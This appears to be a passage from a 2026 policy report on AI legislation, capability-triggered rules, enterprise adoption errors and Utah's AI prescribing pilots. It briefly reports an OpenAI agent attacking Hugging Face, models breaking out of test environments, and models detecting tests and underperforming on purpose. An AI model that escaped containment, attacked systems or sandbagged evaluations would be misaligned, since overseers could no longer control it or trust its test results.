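| Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz (Democrats) | A new board sets enforceable standards and sees new models 45 days before release. Developers report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is under imminent threat. |
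| Senators John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Unpublished in September |

The FRONTIER Act would also require independent safety reviews and incident reports, according to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Much of what these bills require is therefore evidence-generating policy of the kind Bommasani and colleagues recommend. A member of Congress who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 1% could reasonably vote to require incident reports.

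At least one member of Congress responded directly to new evidence about what AI can do. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models. He also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September.

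### Why Congress did not act in September

An AI safety law looked possible for a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the November midterm elections as "essentially shut". By September 29, the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

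Some leaders thought the danger was small. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry's fears about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. But he also argued that the US would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. That argument doesn't depend on how large the danger is, so if he meant it, a higher estimate of the danger might not have changed his position.

Others accepted that there was a danger but disagreed about the remedy. On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call, Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety but thought the bill gave the new board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard that also dealt with the patchwork of state laws. A single objection is enough to block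 unanimous consent, so the outcome doesn't show what the other senators believed. Warner said he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress didn't need to act.

Party interests probably mattered too. Three Republicans and seven Democrats signed a letter on September 16 asking House leaders to respond to recent "warning shots", so there was concern about AI in both parties. But the president opposed new rules, and a Republican who supported them would have had to disagree with him in public weeks before an election. The parties were also divided over state laws. Some Democrats disliked the FRONTIER Act because it would override those laws, while Cruz considered a federal override essential.

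Lobbying is harder to assess because the companies wanted different things. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks in Cruz's committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Disagreement between companies can stall a bill even if each wants some law, but the reports do not show that this disagreement changed any senator's vote.

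Congress also had limited time for AI legislation. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, doubted that any AI bill would get a vote, citing the short working period and other priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that their party did not discuss AI regulation in depth at its September 15 policy lunch. Beliefs about AI presumably affected the agenda too, since members who were sure that AI threatened the country would have made time for it.

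On this evidence, low estimates of the danger explain only part of the inaction. They fit Johnson's remarks, but not Cruz's objection or the failure of modest measures that even a mildly worried member could support. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November election results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If those changes happen because different people hold the seats, they will be weak evidence that anyone learned more about AI.

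Researchers could separate these explanations by asking members how likely they think a specified AI disaster is, and how likely it would have to be before they supported a particular bill. If most members already give a higher figure for the first question than for the second, better briefings on AI are unlikely to get the bill passed. Many members might decline to answer, since more than half of local government officials feel too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

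### President Trump's changing statements

President Trump spoke about AI rules repeatedly that autumn, and his reasons for resisting them changed.

| Date in 2026 | What Trump said | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Critics are "bringing up things that won't happen", and "whoever wins AI wins". | The probability of harm and the cost of rules |
| September 14 | The danger is a "hoax", and the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. | The probability of harm and existing safeguards |
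| September 24 | "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice) | Existing safeguards |
| Early November | "I don't mind guardrails", if they don't put the US far behind China. | The cost of rules |
| November 19 | AI is "almost completely good", but its "bad elements" need careful management. | The probability of harm |

The September 13 remarks come from *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), the September 24 remarks from Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), and the November interview from Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

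Trump may have come to see more danger in AI between September and November. Or he may have held the same view throughout and stressed different parts of it to reporters, television viewers and foreign leaders. He never gave a probability, so nobody can tell whether or how much his estimate of the danger changed. Someone whose estimate rose from 1% to 10% might still oppose most AI rules if they thought the rules could make the US lose the race with China.

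His administration's actions are not much clearer. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. On September 29, he and a group of technology executives signed a joint commitment that makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely. The commitment states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but gives no date or condition.

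The wording of the November 19 speech is uncertain. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", but Business Standard's headline, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), has "robust". Trump could oppose globalist regulation and still sign a strict American law, but he probably would not sign one if he opposes robust regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) fits "globalist" better. A company or legislator planning for the next year could draw opposite conclusions depending on which report they read.

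### The European Union's delay

In July 2026, the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

An official could support delaying the EU AI Act's high-risk rules whatever they thought of frontier models, so the delay is weak evidence that European governments had become less worried about powerful AI. "High-risk" in the Act mainly refers to uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, which even a simple model can do badly. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it pointed out that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late.

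The Act has separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models. A February commentary by the think tank BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gave August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. The July amendment delayed some rules but also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The delay still harms people whom badly tested systems reject for jobs or loans, and the amount of harm depends more on how many employers and banks use such systems than on how capable the best models are.

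### Rules triggered by measured capability

Legislators who disagree about the future of AI may still agree on a rule that takes effect only when a model reaches a stated level of capability. For example, a law could require stronger security for any model that passes a test of its ability to help make biological weapons.

Let *a* be the chance that a model with the dangerous capability appears, and *h* the chance that it then causes the loss *L* if there is no safeguard. A safeguard that everyone must pay for now is worth adopting if *ahL* is greater than *C*. With a triggered rule, the cost arises only if the capability appears, so the condition is

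*ahL* > *aC*, or *h* > *C*/*L*

The forecast *a* cancels out of the decision on the triggered rule, if testing is free. If *C* is 2, *L* is 100 and *h* is 10%, paying for the safeguard now makes sense only when *a* is above 20%, so a legislator who gives the capability a 5% chance will vote against paying now, and one who gives it a 60% chance will vote in favour. Both should accept the triggered rule, because *h* is above *C*/*L*, which is 2%. But the tests cost money even if no model ever fails one. The more sceptical legislator expects a benefit of 0.05 × (10 − 2) = 0.4, and should support the rule only if testing costs less than that.

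AI companies already use estimates of a model's capabilities to trigger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to need them, according to Bommasani and colleagues. That year, OpenAI raised its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which AI Digest's forecasters had thought unlikely. A law triggered by that rating would have taken effect despite their forecast.

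Legislators would still have to trust the test and agree on *h*, which is often where they differ most. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that some have performed below their real ability in experiments. If a test misses half the dangerous models, the rule loses half its benefit, and officials may overestimate how safe they are.

A result close to the threshold for a legal duty can also lead to a dispute. Anthropic said publicly that its research had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and METR's figure for one indicator was 1.97. If the threshold had been 2, Anthropic's lawyers and the regulator could have argued for months about a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement.

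Some laws use the amount of computation that went into training a model, rather than tests of its capabilities, to decide whether to cover it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and an order by President Biden, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers can estimate a model's training computation before training begins, so they know early whether a rule will cover them. But it is a poor guide to danger, partly because developers can now improve a model's answers by using more computation after training. A threshold can also miss small specialised tools. BISI notes that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues would use training computation only as a simple first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look.

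Capability tests also depend on what companies disclose. A regulator can repeat a test on a model that is on sale, but for an unreleased one it needs the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York to show that a rule can have little effect if companies decide whether it applies to them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their models, but the frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and what happens when a model crosses one.

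Warner's bill would address part of this problem by giving a federal board access to models 45 days before release. That is long enough for METR's usual evaluation, but not for a study like its eleven-week assessment of Anthropic. Access at that point might also come too late, since the models that broke out of test environments in 2026 did so while their developers were still testing them. A rule that applied once a company began using a model internally would cover that period, but the regulator would then need access to work that companies guard closely.

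Lawmakers will also have to revise the triggers as AI changes. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission consider criteria besides computation, such as test results and the number of business users, and lets a panel of scientists issue an alert about a model below the computation limit. These scientists may disagree as much as forecasters do, but they can test the model.

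## How wrong estimates affect decisions to adopt AI

Managers who are thinking of using AI have decision thresholds too, and theirs are easier to calculate than a legislator's because they can count successes and failures. Suppose an insurer wants an AI system to settle small claims without anyone checking its work. Each claim it gets right saves $40 in staff time, and each mistake that nobody notices costs $200. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, the average gain per claim is

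40*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 240*p* − 200

This is positive only if *p* is above 200/240, or about 83%. A manager who believes the success rate is 95% expects to gain $28 per claim. If the true rate is 75%, the insurer loses $20 per claim, or $200,000 over 10,000 claims.

If the manager believes the rate is 75% when it is 95%, the insurer turns down a system that would have gained it $280,000. This error costs more in the example but is harder to notice, because bad settlements lead to complaints while missed savings don't appear in the accounts.

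The threshold also depends on what a mistake costs. At $2,000 per mistake, it rises to 98%, and a system that is right 95% of the time loses $62 per claim.

### The cost of checking

Suppose an employee can check each claim for $15 and catches 80% of the mistakes. The employee then settles those claims by hand, so the insurer saves nothing on them but avoids the $200 loss. The average gain becomes

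40*p* − 200 × 0.2 × (1 − *p*) − 15 = 80*p* − 55

| True success rate | Gain per claim without checks | Gain per claim with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$56 | −$7 |
| 75% | −$20 | +$5 |
| 95% | +$28 | +$21 |

With checks, the system is worth using at any success rate above 69%. Above about 91%, the checks cost more than they save. A manager who wrongly believes the rate is 95% will drop checks that would have turned a loss into a small gain. But checks only help if the checker is careful. If a careless employee catches only half the mistakes, the insurer loses $10 per claim at a 75% success rate.

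The formula treats every failed draft as useless, but an employee can sometimes fix a flawed draft quickly. The Congressional Research Service's published results on AI bill summaries don't include how long those fixes would take.

### Staff cuts that came too early

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of an AI voice bot. It soon reversed the decision, apologised and told Information Age it "should have been more thorough" in assessing which roles it needed. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank had said the bot reduced calls, but calls were rising and team leaders had to help answer them. The union says management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase would last for months.

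The bank may have been right about what the bot could do. If a bot handles a fifth of calls and the number of calls then rises by a quarter, staff have as many to answer as before (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

The Swedish payments company Klarna is a better-known example, but it reversed course less than is often suggested. In 2024, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Finextra reports that the workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 as people left, and that Siemiatkowski hoped to reach 2,000. A year later, he said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. But the new human support team began with two freelancers, according to Fortune (2025), and Outsource Accelerator reports that the assistant still handled about two-thirds of inquiries. The figure of 700 employees described how much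 work the assistant did and was little evidence of the work's quality.

Reversals make news, so a few cases can't show how common these mistakes are. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) makes a broader comparison. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. The share expecting cuts over the following year then rose to 39%. If cuts fall short of expectations by the same proportion, about 17% of organisations will make them. The respondents may not have overestimated AI, though, because a firm can find it as capable as expected and still keep its staff. The German tax firms, for example, raised their estimates of what software could do without changing their hiring plans.

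Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) argue in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* that many employers act on what AI might soon do. Their report for the Return on AI Institute draws on a survey of 1,006 senior executives. According to HRTech Cube's *Study*, only 2% of organisations had made large staff cuts because of AI they had already introduced, while nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of future gains. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* adds that 60% had cut staff in anticipation, which the report describes as thirty times the number of cuts from real use.

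That ratio is misleading because the 2% covers only large cuts, while the 60% seems to cover cuts of any size, including planned ones. The hiring figure is also hard to reconcile with the central banks' survey, in which more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firms. The institute may have surveyed companies unusually committed to AI.

Many employers that cut jobs because of AI seem to have refilled some of them. The workforce firm Careerminds polled 600 human resources professionals whose organisations had recently made layoffs. Of the organisations with AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles and 35.6% for more than half, according to HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. Even if they all rehired the minimum for their group, the average employer would have refilled about 26% of the roles it cut. Some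 may have rehired because business picked up, rather than because AI performed worse than they expected.

Employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 US job cuts in 2025, only 4.5% of all layoffs, according to a count cited by The Washington Times (2026). AI may not be the real reason for all of these cuts, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting that sales fell. Angelo (2026) reports that 80% of 350 executives at large companies surveyed by the research firm Gartner reported workforce reductions, but the companies that had made them did not get higher returns.

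Layoffs can also reduce the productivity gains used to justify them. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of job reviews and companies' financial results. They found that layoffs attributed to AI worsened employees' attitudes to it, and that these attitudes were among the best predictors of productivity at firms using AI. However, struggling companies probably have both more layoffs and unhappier staff, so the layoffs may not fully explain the worse attitudes.

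### Pressure to report success

Board members rarely see a system's success rate for themselves. They rely on managers, many of whom feel they have to report progress. In a survey of 501 senior US technology leaders by the software company BairesDev, 79% felt pressure at least sometimes to overstate the progress or impact of their AI projects (Erolin, 2026, *4 in 5 Tech Leaders Feel Pressure to Overstate AI Progress*). Futurum's *The New AI Workforce* reports a much lower figure, 30%, from 775 technology leaders and practitioners.

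Differences between the survey questions probably explain part of the gap. Futurum's figure covers pressure from leadership, while BairesDev's includes pressure from any executive or stakeholder, and only 46% of BairesDev's respondents named senior executives or the board as the main source. BairesDev also left out organisations with no active AI projects. Neither survey shows how many managers exaggerated. In the insurance example, a manager who reports 75% as 95% makes a system that needs checking look as if it can work alone.

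Many companies would struggle to catch such an exaggeration. In HFS Research's *AI is ready, but your operating model and change muscle are not*, 72% of 101 senior executives said their organisation had no consistent, trusted way to measure the value of AI. HFS concludes that the models are capable and the problem is how companies organise work. It produced the report with Wipro, which sells help with reorganising it.

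Some leaders' expectations also seem to depend little on their experience with AI. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports a survey of 116 directors, executives and senior managers by the consultancy Pearl Meyer. About half of those whose companies had introduced AI throughout the business were confident that it would bring significant gains within 18 months, and so were about half of those whose companies had not started. But if the respondents were spread evenly over the four stages of adoption, each group had only about 29 people, so the survey could easily have missed a 20-point difference between groups.

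Boards may be pushing for speed without knowing much about the technology. The consultancy BCG found that 61% of 351 chief executives thought their boards were rushing AI, and that directors who were less confident in their knowledge of AI were more likely to want to go faster. BCG's announcement gives conflicting figures, one-third and 63%, for the share of chief executives who think boards overestimate AI. The chief executives' answers are opinions about boards, and BCG did not test what either group knows.

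### Late preparation for AI that finds software flaws

A company that decides not to use AI may still face attackers who use it. Suppose a company takes 60 days to install security fixes because it assumes attackers need 90 days to exploit a new flaw. If AI lets attackers do it in 10 days, the company is exposed to each flaw for 50 days. If another company overestimates attackers and installs every fix within 5 days, it pays for overtime and is more likely to break its own systems.

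In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that the rush could cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to such patching. The rush suggests that many organisations had not prepared for so many flaws at once. But even a well-prepared security team can't fix a flaw before someone finds it, so some of the hurry was unavoidable.

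Security chiefs who relied on forecasts would have had little reason to expect such rapid progress, since even AI Digest's forecasters underestimated AI's cybersecurity scores for 2025. No published survey seems to have recorded what security chiefs expected, so nobody can say how far they underestimated AI or how much of the delay came from tight budgets and old software.

### Poor models and poor implementation

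A project can fail because the model can't do the work or because the organisation uses it badly. If the model is too weak, the manager should wait for a better one and test again. If staff gave the model incomplete information or had no time to learn how to use it, a better model may fail for the same reason.

Ford's experience with quality control shows how hard it can be to separate the two. In Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Charles Poon, who heads vehicle hardware engineering, says Ford "mistakenly" thought that giving AI the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Over three years, Ford added more than 350 experienced engineers, who review designs, train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools. Some reports described this as rehiring people whom AI had replaced, but Ford later said it had promoted some of the engineers from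 within and recruited others.

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* that Ford also kept using AI, including a vision system that checks parts at 33 plants. In one year, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in an initial quality ranking, but it had also reorganised its engineering and manufacturing teams in 2023, so the ranking doesn't show how much the engineers or the AI contributed. Poon attributes the AI's shortcomings to its lack of experienced engineers' knowledge. If so, Ford's managers overestimated what the tools could do with the information they were given, and a stronger model with the same information might also have disappointed them.

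A manager can check whether poor results come from the AI system or from the organisation by giving the system past cases, along with everything a good employee would have known. If it does well on these but badly in daily use, the organisation is probably the cause.

*Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) argues that organisations can lose much or all of AI's benefit even when the technology works. It describes an organisation's effectiveness at using AI as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how well its structure supports the people using AI and one for how well its incentives do. If both are 0.7, effectiveness is only 0.49, so two moderate problems can waste about half of what AI offers. The paper doesn't measure these numbers in real organisations, but it cites experiments in which AI's effect depended on the task and the worker. In one, AI raised the productivity of customer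 support agents by 15% on average and by up to 36% for the least skilled. In another, management consultants were 19 percentage points less likely to be right when they used AI for a task beyond its abilities.

A board might also cancel an AI project too soon if it judges the project during an early dip in profit margins. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate how far large US companies had adopted AI, based on their annual reports, and put 11% in the top category for 2025. Profit margins followed a J-curve, falling in the early stages of adoption and rising in the later ones. But the study can't show that AI caused the fall or the rise, and it found no link between adoption and revenue per employee.

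### Utah's staged pilot

An organisation can limit the damage from a wrong estimate by starting small. Suppose the insurer's manager thinks success rates of 95% and 75% are equally likely. Using the system on 10,000 claims without checks would gain $40,000 on average, and checking every claim would gain $130,000. The manager could instead start by checking the first 100 claims thoroughly. About 5 would be wrong at the higher rate and 25 at the lower one, so the manager could easily tell which rate was right. Dropping the checks if the rate was 95% and keeping them if it was 75% would gain about $160,000 on average.

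Utah is introducing AI prescribing in stages. In October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

| Patients | What the physician does | Highest plausible error rate if there have been no errors |
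|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | About 3% after 100 patients |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | About 0.6% after 500 patients |
| After 500 | Checks a sample each week | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column uses 95% confidence. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

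*q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

A single error in the first 100 cases would raise the limit from about 3% to about 4.7%.

Whether 500 cases without an error are enough depends on how much harm an error does. The insurer in the example can tolerate an error rate of almost 17% without any checks. If each mistake cost $20,000 instead of $200, it could tolerate only 0.2%, and it would need about 1,500 cases without an error to be confident that the system's error rate was that low. Another Utah pilot covers drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure, where mistakes are usually more serious than with acne creams.

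In that pilot, which began in January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. A physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If the first 250 contain no errors, the true error rate could still be 1.2%. Deseret News reported in January that Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. But choosing a treatment is a different task from deciding whether a renewal is safe. Physicians can also be wrong, and some disagreements do no harm.

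In April, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended in a letter that the Doctronic pilot be suspended (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state approved three more AI pilots by October, including Nolla's (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says these 12-month agreements are meant to produce data on how AI performs in practice and are not product endorsements.

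Even a perfect record in the first 500 cases would leave some dangers unseen. If the system's choices seriously harm one patient in 10,000, there is only a 5% chance that any of the first 500 will be harmed. Some harms also take months to appear, and a physician who reviews the decision may never hear what happened to the patient.

The record also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, a physician who checks 20 prescriptions a week has a 64% chance of finding an error in the first week. That chance falls to 18% if the update raises the rate only to 1%. Nolla could reduce this risk by running each new version on the first 500 patients' cases before releasing it.

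Later patients may also differ from the early ones. If a group with particular medical needs makes up 2% of patients, only about ten of the first 500 will belong to it. Ten cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26% in that group, even if the overall record is good.

All these figures assume that physicians notice every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.75%, instead of 0.6%, after 500 patients with no recorded errors. Physicians may catch fewer if they see the AI's choice first and are inclined to agree with it. Utah could measure this by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before they see what the system prescribed.
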